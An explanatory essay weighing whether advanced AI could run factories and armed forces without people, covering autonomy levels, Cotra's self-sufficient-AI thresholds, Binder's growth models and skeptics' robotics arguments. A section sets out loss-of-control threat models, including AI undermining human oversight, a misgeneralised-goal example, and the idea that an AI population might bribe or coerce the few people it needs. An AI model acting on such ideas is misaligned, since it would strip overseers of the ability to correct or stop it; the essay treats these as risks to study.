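# Whether advanced AI could run factories and armed forces without people, and what that would mean for human control

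## What the claim says and how it can be measured

Full automation of industry and war would mean that AI systems, working through robots and other machines, could run nearly all industrial production and military operations without human help. Some researchers think this could come within about ten years. Others think machines will need human help for decades. The debate is confusing partly because people use the same words for very different things. A drone that picks its own target and a machine economy that digs its own ore are both automation, but the gap between them is so large that the existence of the drone is poor evidence that the economy is near.

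### A ladder of autonomy

It helps to picture a ladder on which each step up takes away another kind of work that people do.

At the lowest level, AI software decides who does what and when, and people do the physical work. Some car plants already work partly like this. *Risks and opportunities of AI-based worker management systems*, a case study from the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a Belgian plant whose assembly line is set to produce a car about every 60 seconds, so even a small delay at one workstation can greatly reduce output. The systems EU-OSHA studied in such plants allocate tasks, monitor performance and support decisions in real time.

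The military example is the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used this software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. US officials said publicly that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven also matches military units to missions, which Tech Brew compared to Uber matching drivers to passengers. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, insisted that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, RTÉ reported, so Maven sits low even on this rung. A pure example has to come from a thought experiment in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. They imagine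 workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do.

At the next level, AI operates the machines and people maintain them. A factory, or part of one, that runs with no workers on the floor is called a lights-out or dark factory. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has one where robots build other robots and can go unsupervised for up to 30 days. Weapons reached this level early. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, and in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). But people still have to build these drones, store them and take them to the launch site.

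On the next rung up, AI also handles maintenance and repair, and the examples become hypothetical. Lee worries about a robot that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory that made it because a motor in its elbow has worn out. In a plant on this rung, other machines would find the worn motor and replace it. Machines would also refuel, rearm and repair drones between flights at an air base on this rung.

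On the top rung, AI also supplies and rebuilds the whole chain. For a chip factory, Cotra writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings that house the chips and the power stations that feed them. An army on this rung would replace its lost drones starting from raw ore. The far end of Cotra's forecasts is a world where every country relies wholly on an entirely automated military.

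### What AI could do and what people have let it do

Each rung can be read as a claim about capability, meaning that AI could do the job, or about deployment, meaning that someone has given it the job. Many arguments about automation go wrong by confusing the two.

Cotra imagines that AI systems could build and maintain power stations by operating robots, but people still did the work. If everyone then died, the AI systems might struggle to build enough robots before the grid failed, though she allows that they might find a clever way around the problem.

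Weapons today have the same gap between what they can do alone and what people let them do. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can carry out its whole mission cycle alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act as well as on its engineering.

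AI systems can also be deployed before they work well. Tech Brew reported that, as of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects only about 60% of the time in US military tests. Two years later it was helping to pick targets at a pace of a thousand a day, though it may well have improved in between. So using an AI system for a job does not show that it does the job well, just as keeping a person in the job does not show that the system would fail without them.

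### Self-sufficient AI, and three thresholds on the way

When the chain is the one AI itself depends on, the top of the ladder is called self-sufficient AI. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) uses the term for a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The population includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Her test is whether the AIs would keep making more copies of themselves if every human died tomorrow.

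To meet Cotra's definition, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on, not merely stay switched on. More efficient software would let them run some more copies of themselves, but once those gains ran out, they would need more chips and power. In the long run, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. Cotra deliberately includes deployment in the definition because she expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own production as soon as they can. She argues that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future rather than the definition.

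Self-sufficiency is a single point that would come late. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed three thresholds for measuring progress towards it in any sector of the economy. Let *B* be a sector's output when people and AI systems both work in it, *P* its output if the AI systems vanished and people carried on, and *M* its output if the people vanished and the machines carried on.

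- Adequacy: *M* is greater than zero. Machines alone produce something, however little.
- Parity: *M* is greater than *P*. Losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people would.
- Supremacy: *M* is greater than *B*. Output would rise if the people left.

Farming shows why the notation is useful. Cotra estimates that giving up tractors, weeders and other machinery would cut output by well over 90%. Removing the people instead would cut it by 100%, because nobody would operate the machines. *M* is therefore zero, and farming has not reached even adequacy. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. Neither percentage is a share of the work, so the first does not show that farming is more than 90% automated.

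At parity, people may still be better than AI at many tasks within a sector, so removing them would still hurt the sector's performance. Cotra illustrates supremacy with chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a computer's play and costs money. Looser terms can fall anywhere on this scale. For instance, Cotra's definition of the "full automation" of AI research allows progress to slow by up to 25% when the leading company fires its technical staff, which puts it somewhat past parity but short of supremacy.

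In practice, nobody can observe *M* without removing the people. Cotra points out that adequacy will probably pass unnoticed, since no company would hand its work to machines as soon as they could barely keep it going.

### Why "most factories" is a weaker claim than "the whole chain"

Self-sufficiency depends most on the AI production stack, meaning everything needed to make and run AI: mines, chip plants and their suppliers, power stations, data centres and the people who maintain them. A forecast that most factories will run without workers could come true even if this stack were still far from able to run without people.

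Automating "most factories" doesn't ensure that a supply chain can run without people, because the chain needs every necessary step to work. If machines can do 990 of a chain's 1,000 necessary steps without help, the chain is 99% automated on average. Without people, though, the other ten steps stop, and so does everything downstream once stocks run out. Counting factories also leaves out a great deal of work done elsewhere. Lee's examples are mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. He argues that a robot may do 99% of such a task, but the remaining 1% needs a person on site, even if the site is a mine in Chile.

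It is also hard to say where the stack ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, told Cotra that the chips and energy behind AI are difficult to separate from the rest of the economy. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do the odd jobs that nobody would bother to automate one by one. The weakest-link picture is a little too strict, because an industry can sometimes redesign a step it cannot perform. Lee himself suggests, for example, that robots with clumsy hands could get a lot done if machines had bigger knobs.

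For these reasons, the number of people an AI population still needs may be a better measure than a percentage. Cotra and Lee discuss this number, which one could in principle track from year to year. Cotra guesses that it is in the tens of millions today. She would like someone to map the stack properly and find out, because a system that needs a million willing people is in a very different position from one that needs a thousand, whom it might be able to bribe or coerce.

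### Why firing is a small part of running an army

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The Pentagon's directive uses similar wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which warns that international forums have no agreed definition. Three common phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action or, in the Pentagon's version, must have picked the target or group of targets. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the machine. With a human out of the loop, no person can step in before the machine acts. These phrases apply equally well to a power grid or a production line.

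None of them measures how capable the machine's AI is. The Harpy ran on 1990s electronics, while as of April 2026 the US military was not publicly known to use any of the most advanced AI models inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). They also leave out most of the army.

*The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021), a study by the Congressional Budget Office, reports that major combat units hold only about a third of US military personnel. Most of the others move supplies, maintain equipment, recruit, train and administer. An armored brigade has about 4,040 soldiers of its own, but about 16,330 when its share of support and overhead is included.

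Drones have reduced the need for people less than one might expect. A squadron of 12 Reapers, which fly with nobody on board, has 380 military personnel directly and 1,020 in all. For 12 F-16 fighters, which carry pilots, CBO gives 420 and 1,260. The comparison is rough because the aircraft do different jobs, but a squadron without pilots on board plainly still needs many people. These figures also count only people in uniform, not the workers who build the aircraft and missiles. An army that had to do without those workers would again be limited by the weakest link in its supply chain.

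### Misaligned AI and loss of control

So far the question has been what machines could do without people. What people could still do about the machines needs two more terms.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment does not require malice or much intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

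Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems, either because the systems resist or because people have come to depend on them. Official definitions tend to focus on the AI system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as given in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. It lists three conditions for active loss: the AI must be capable of undermining control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where it has the chance. Passive loss does not require the propensity, because it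 can occur even with a perfectly obedient system if people cannot manage without it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and start from the human side. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If the software behind a country's food supply failed and no one could do the work by hand, people would have lost control of something they care about without any machine taking it. This definition is very broad (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues accept that such losses have long been possible), but it covers a danger that definitions built around a rebellious machine leave out.

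Two disputes remain. The first is whether and when machines could reach the top of the ladder. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. The second is how progress up the ladder would affect human control. This matters even if Lee is right about robot hands and Chilean mines, because people might hand over decisions they can't take back while machines are still much lower on the ladder.

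## The case that machines could run industry soon after human-level AI

Cotra and Lee disagree more about whether AI would have enough robots than about its mental abilities. In their debate, Cotra recalls Lee writing that AI might well have the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but would not have enough robots to use them. People who expect fast automation think the robots would follow within a few years, because an AI that could do people's mental work could also run the machines that build more machines.

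Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes this case in the most detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder asks what would happen to the economy if AI could do human work at a competitive cost. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour.

Binder's projected growth rates depend on human-level AI and would not apply if it never arrives. He does not argue that it is near, and writes that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He complains that economists mostly avoid considering its effects by denying that it will arrive. For example, one Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade was based on AI's abilities staying roughly at their 2023 level.

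### Robots lack control more than hardware

Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense.

As evidence that the hardware is good enough, Binder points to machines that do skilled work under human control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. People have since built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles, and surgeons have operated through robotic arms. Because someone still had to pay the operator, using these machines was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. If an AI replaced the operator, it would make sense to build general-purpose machinery for many more jobs.

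Binder argues that an AI that could do all remote work should also be able to drive an excavator, because remote work is harder than it sounds. It includes the work of mechanical engineers and animators, which takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. The argument is almost true by definition, because steering a submersible from a ship is itself a remote job. But it depends heavily on the AI being able to do every remote job, since an AI could do nineteen out of twenty superbly and still be clumsy with a robot arm.

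Existing systems provide some direct evidence too. Large language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. AI trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Cotra likewise leans towards blaming humanoid robots' limited usefulness on their brains rather than their bodies.

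Critics doubt that robot hands are good enough, that robots would last, and that AI could pick up tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of skilled workers. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Many of those people presumably also had a good hand, which weakens the example a bit. He also argues that production demands dexterity only because engineers designed it around workers with hands. A robot with a drill built into its arm, for example, doesn't need to grip one.

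Much of industry may not need human-like robots. *Toward deep automation*, from the newsletter AI Prospects, argues that assembling unique parts into specialised equipment is among the hardest work to automate and among the least important, because it is rare. Factories could shed most of their labour without automating it. This supports the forecast for most factories, but in a supply chain with no people, machines would have to do the rare jobs too.

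### What a robot would earn

In Binder's simplest calculation, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces one worker at a time who costs $30 an hour. The robot would earn back its price after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock. In a full year of 8,760 hours, it would do about $260,000 worth of work.

The price is a guess at what the robot would cost if mass-produced. The Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its larger Optimus for $20,000. Binder's longer technical account, the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates that current humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they use parts similar to a car's and could plausibly cost less than $100,000 in volume. At $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in about 20 weeks. If it also worked at half a person's speed, it would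 take about nine months, which many businesses would still consider an excellent investment.

Durability matters more. A robot that wore out beyond repair after a week would have done about $5,000 worth of work, a sixth of its price. This calculation leaves out maintenance.

It also leaves out the AI that controls the robot. For that, the series uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's rough estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. On this estimate, a server costing about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace some 130 workers and would pay for itself within weeks. But the plausible range around the estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If matching a worker took a hundred times more computing, the same server would replace about one person and take several years to pay for itself. Replying to comments as djbinder, Binder accepts that a thousandfold shortfall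 in efficiency could slow growth considerably, but he expects the slowdown to be short because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

### From one robot to a whole economy

Even if a robot pays for itself in six weeks, the economy would not necessarily double that fast. The money a robot earns can buy a second robot only if a factory has spare capacity to make it, and more factories need more steel, power and machine tools.

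The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the growth argument in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers grows slowly. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so today's growth has to come mainly from innovation. If machines could substitute for almost all workers, that limit would disappear, and Hanson thinks the economy could plausibly double every month or so. He compares this with earlier eras, in which the doubling time fell from about 250,000 years among foragers to 1,000 years under farming and 15 years under industry.

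Hanson counts only about five such jumps ever, so he reasons that nearly all the feedback loops people can imagine must fail to cause one. He still favours this loop because factories already make capital quickly and the missing ingredient is easy to name. But his monthly figure is based on how fast factories produce equipment and, unlike Binder's calculation, does not follow the supply chain back to the mine.

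#### Input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The row for aluminium, for example, shows how much of it aircraft makers use, and the column for aluminium smelting shows how much electricity and ore smelters use. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was off by a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

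Also in the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting its own products. A made-up economy with two industries, machines and steel, illustrates his method.

1. Making $100 of machines a year takes $40 of steel and $100 of installed machinery.
2. Making that $40 of steel takes another $80 of installed machinery, so the economy needs $180 of machinery in all.
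3. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, $18 of the new machines replace it. The other $82 add to the stock.
4. The stock grows by 82/180, or about 46% a year. If growth compounds continuously, it doubles in about a year and a half.

For hundreds of industries, the same balance looks like this:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *Ax* is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and *Dx* replaces worn-out capital. *K* is the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so *gKx* is the new capital the economy needs to grow at rate *g*. Household consumption does not appear because the calculation sets it to zero. Only one value of *g* allows every industry to grow at the same pace with nothing left over, and it is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. The calculation also gives the mix of industries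 needed for that rate, which in the toy economy is $40 of steel for every $100 of machines.

A shortcut shows what drives the result. Let *r* be the yearly surplus per dollar of capital, after paying for inputs and wear, and let *s* be the share of that surplus that people reinvest. Then:

*g* = *s* × *r*

The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by *g*. If *r* is 0.7, the economy doubles in about one year when people reinvest everything and in about two years when they reinvest half.

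#### Binder's result

Using 2017 tables for 402 US industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested half its output.

The shortcut gives a doubling time of 24 months with half reinvested, and it differs from Binder's figure mostly because of *r*. The shortcut assumes one kind of capital with a fixed yield, whereas Binder's yield depends on the mix of industries and on how many hours the plants run. With the cost of robots included and plants running around the clock apart from normal downtime, the series gives a growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling time of ten to eleven months. Halving that rate gives a doubling time of about 21 months, close to Binder's figure.

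Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories now would be pointless because nobody is available to staff them. In an economy growing at top speed, construction would rise from about 5% of output to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

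Those small shares are why Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate. But in his own series, with plants running their current hours, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. That slowdown is not negligible, though growth would still be explosive by any historical standard.

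The estimate is cautious because it assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves and keeps production methods that suit human workers. It also does not depend much on which country's data are used. With less detailed tables, doubling times range from about 1.0 years using French data to 1.8 using German data, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data are unreliable.

### Energy, minerals and construction delays

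Binder tests the most obvious physical limits one at a time. Each row below adds a complication to the row before it. The doubling times follow from the growth rates in the series.

| What the calculation includes | Current operating hours | Around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining capital costs doubled | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
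| Delays in installing equipment and buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Energy is the physical limit that slows growth the most. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take perhaps 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and an economy five times today's size would need more than remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. He therefore models an economy run on electricity. With solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 costs, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45, and with nuclear power it falls to 0.50. Doubling would then take about a year and a half.

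The table only partly reflects this, because its mining row allows for a costlier energy supply but not for the full fall to 0.45. If delays and consumption reduced the solar figure in the same proportion as in the table, the doubling time would be a little over three years. So the popular claim of a doubling every year is close to the best case. The more cautious estimate is about three times slower, but still much faster than the decades a doubling takes now.

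Minerals matter less. Iron is abundant, and even the poorest usable ores are about half as rich as the best. Copper is scarcer. The ores being mined have fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and Binder expects the capital needed per tonne to double in an economy five times today's size. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring, though it would be bulkier. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the yearly growth rate by only about two percentage points during the economy's first few doublings.

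Construction delays hurt a fast-growing economy much more than a slow one. If output doubles every ten months, money tied up in an unfinished factory for two years could otherwise have doubled more than twice. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Because builders add materials gradually, the average delay between adding materials and using the factory is about half the construction time. Even if buildings took two years and equipment was delayed by three months, the growth rate would still be 0.57 per year, doubling output about every 1.2 years.

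A shortage of some critical part is harder to rule out. When a commenter raised semiconductors as a possible bottleneck, djbinder answered that chip plants are too small a share of the necessary capital. He added that he had not investigated in detail and that a larger sector in his tables might hide the problem. Tables of industries and counts of factories can both miss a small step that the rest of production depends on.

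### Starting from today's economy

No economy would start with the ideal mix of industries. The United States, for example, makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the transition from the current mix to the ideal one. Binder uses a simpler table of 71 industries and asks how fast a planner could expand production without letting anyone's consumption fall below its current level.

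In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months because the starting amounts are so small. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to double because power stations need so much capital, and Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. Electricity takes 4.3 years to double at current operating hours, or 2.4 years if plants run around the clock. With round-the-clock operation, a half-year construction delay and a 50% savings rate, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and a 30% savings rate, the first takes nearly seven years. Robots go from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years.

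Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, which would push up the price of physical goods. The early years might therefore not feel like abundance, and more people might work in factories for a while.

Binder's planner starts with a mature automated economy and makes no mistakes. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity and learn how to build automated plants. But much of the economy may already be automated by the time human-level AI arrives, which would shorten the transition. Binder acknowledges both points and does not try to estimate which effect is larger.

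The growth of robot production so far is weak evidence either way. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that humanoid production is growing quickly, but from tiny numbers, and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Doubling from a few hundred robots is much easier than doubling from 500,000. It also notes that makers have had little reason to invest in automated production lines yet, so growth could continue if the robots become useful.

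In an introduction to a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the tables are good evidence that neither ordinary physical inputs nor the cost of capital rules out very fast growth, but they can't show that AI will be able to do every job in them.

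### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An earlier research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), divides the process into three stages, starting before robots can replace people. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough.

In the first, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives each of them advice while coordinating whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as the product of three gains:

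- Workers become about twice as productive, because studies find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Organisations become about three times as productive, because the top firms produce roughly three times the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people who have lost office jobs move into physical work.

This tenfold estimate is probably the weakest number in the case. Top firms are productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts part of the benefit twice. Better instructions also don't create power stations, and in Binder's model electricity production cannot double within two years even when labour is free. It's therefore hard to see how AI-directed workers could increase physical output tenfold without a long period of construction. A smaller gain is easier to believe, and the later stages don't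 depend on the full tenfold increase.

The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make more robots, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added about half as much value as the physical capital it used, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a robot's earnings. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks,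 at enormous expense. Allowing for this lengthens the estimate to one to two years, and savings on human mental work bring it back to about one.

Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so Binder's yearly doubling is not quite independent confirmation. Both of Forethought's estimates also assume that AI can already operate robots as well as people operate their bodies. Davidson and Hadshar end their appendix more cautiously than they begin, with doubling times "on the order of a few years".

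Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times. If robots followed the same pattern, their growth rate would double after a similar number of doublings. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the bottom up. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so they think machines might eventually double in days or weeks. This stage is much more speculative, and machines could run industry without reaching it.

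#### Energy payback and raw materials

One objection concerns energy payback, the time a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as it took to make. If that is about a year, a solar-powered economy cannot double its panels much faster than once a year, even if it uses all its energy to make them. Defenders of faster growth reply that this limit comes from current panels, not from physics. Some water plants, for example, run on sunlight and double within days. This answers the objection for the distant third stage, but hardly for an economy that uses today's technology. Binder's solar calculation is a better answer there, because it already accounts for building the panels and batteries and still allows a doubling in about a year and a half.

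The other objection is that building factories takes raw materials, whose prices would soar as soon as demand did. Forethought replies that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or mined better. But those adjustments took place in economies that doubled over decades, and substitutes might not arrive quickly enough when demand doubles every year or two. Binder's metal-by-metal estimates are more convincing because they allow for poorer ores without assuming any new discoveries.

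### Cotra's forecast and the order of events

None of these calculations gives a date, but Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She wrote that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries.

Her reasoning depends on the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence applies the thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy first to AI research and then to AI production, the whole production stack. Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hadn't already, and parity perhaps a couple of years later. Millions of AI researchers would then be working instead of thousands of humans, and she thinks supremacy could follow within another year.

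Cotra expects this research to produce AI systems that can learn a new skill from far less data than today's systems need. These systems could then learn to operate robots, mine ore and make chips, so nobody would have to solve robotics, mining and chip-making separately beforehand. The remaining work would mainly be building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. On this view, disappointing research results would delay everything that follows.

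In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives her median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. His own are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a milestone that covers winning wars as well as the production stack. Both of his dates allow for ordinary regulation but mostly not for a determined political effort to slow AI down. He also warns that the gap between two medians overstates the typical wait between the milestones, because each milestone could take a very long time, which pushes the later median further out.

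Greenblatt had recently moved his forecasts earlier because AI was completing software projects that would take people months or years. It succeeded on tasks where it could cheaply test its work, find mistakes and try again, but he found its judgment much worse where checking was expensive. This is a reason for caution about moving from research to production, where a failed batch of chips or a badly built power station is slow and costly to correct. Simulations and the more efficient learning that Cotra expects could reduce the problem, but neither Greenblatt nor Cotra can simply assume that the progress in software will extend to mines and factories.

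Cotra considers a second route, in which very intelligent AI directs laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves, without first building millions of robots. She finds it hard to be confident that the chance of this is very low. Her ten-year forecast rests partly on this route, so readers who think it far-fetched should probably give the forecast somewhat less weight.

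She says she would forecast a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if automation failed to take over more of the production stack.

### Why adoption might be fast

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption of AI within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. AI companies do not face the kind of rules that govern medicine, and they already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could try to do the supplier's work itself. Cotra expects earlier systems to be doing much of the industry's work by the time AI can handle the last remaining jobs, so firms would only have to swap in a better model.

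Companies also have a financial reason to automate. In the debate, Lee doubted that a chip plant would gain much by replacing its staff, since it would save their salaries but might not run any faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from having more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can readily supply, and a shortage of trained workers makes it harder to build plants elsewhere. Because the work is so valuable, she expects companies to train AI on chip workers' unwritten skills as well.

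Binder argues more broadly that competition would drive adoption of the robots. If one US state banned them, construction would move to another. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. With output doubling every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production, and therefore far more weapons. He accepts that regulation would slow adoption and that a few jobs might be hard to automate for a while, but he thinks some country would always find the rewards too tempting to refuse.

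An automated economy might eventually be able to start almost anywhere, as this argument assumes, but at first it would need advanced chips. Cotra's own description of TSMC as the bottleneck suggests that a few companies and governments could have considerable influence over who gets them. That influence would shrink as other countries learned to make their own, so restraint would be easiest to enforce before automated industry had spread.

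## The case that factories will need people for decades

Binder's calculations start from the point when AI can do the work. Timothy B. Lee thinks that robots are a long way from that point and that building enough durable ones would then take many more years. In a debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

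Lee said his forecast was hard to quantify. He based it on a strong intuition from years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots, which kept taking longer than people expected. The forecast covers the whole production stack, and he expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs along the way, so it could still be right even if the world were full of nearly empty factories.

### Hands and touch

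Lee considers the human hand far ahead of the hands of today's humanoid robots because it has a huge number of touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right amount of force. Cotra suspects that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, but allows that their thumbs might be too clumsy or their sense of touch too weak.

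Lee said that some of his ideas about hands probably came from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. In September 2025, Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argued against the plan to train robots on videos of people using their hands. The humanoid makers Tesla and Figure had both adopted this plan. It copies the approach that worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where systems learned their tasks from huge amounts of data.

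Brooks argues that those systems relied on earlier work to capture and process their data. Before speech software learns from sound, for example, engineers split the signal into frequency bands using techniques from telephone networks, whose designers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Writing had already given people a way to store and send language. But people cannot record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else, so robots had no large archive of touch to learn from.

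Brooks's argument holds only if dexterity needs touch. His most vivid evidence is a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip.

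She did light the match, though, and a person who suddenly loses touch may be a poor guide to a machine that never had it. One reader made this point in a comment on the essay and suggested that robots could learn from infrared, ultrasound and other signals instead. Brooks replied that he had no objection, and that he was claiming only that ordinary cameras alone would not be enough. That claim is much narrower than the essay's title, and researchers soon tested it.

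#### The replies from robotics researchers

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had published 15 household challenges that he thought would require more than cameras and simple grippers. Within about three months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots, which had pincers for hands and no force sensors, spread peanut butter, turned a key in a lock and washed a greasy pan. The software could judge force from wrist cameras, which showed how far the knife bent and the bread squashed. Holson had expected peanut butter to require force feedback and keys to require many-fingered hands. He admitted that he was wrong on both counts, in a passage reprinted in the robotsandstartups newsletter's *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

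The robots were still unreliable. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52%, which would be far too low for a production line. The company had not tried to maximise this rate, and most tasks used under nine hours of training data. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times more data. Even so, he cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

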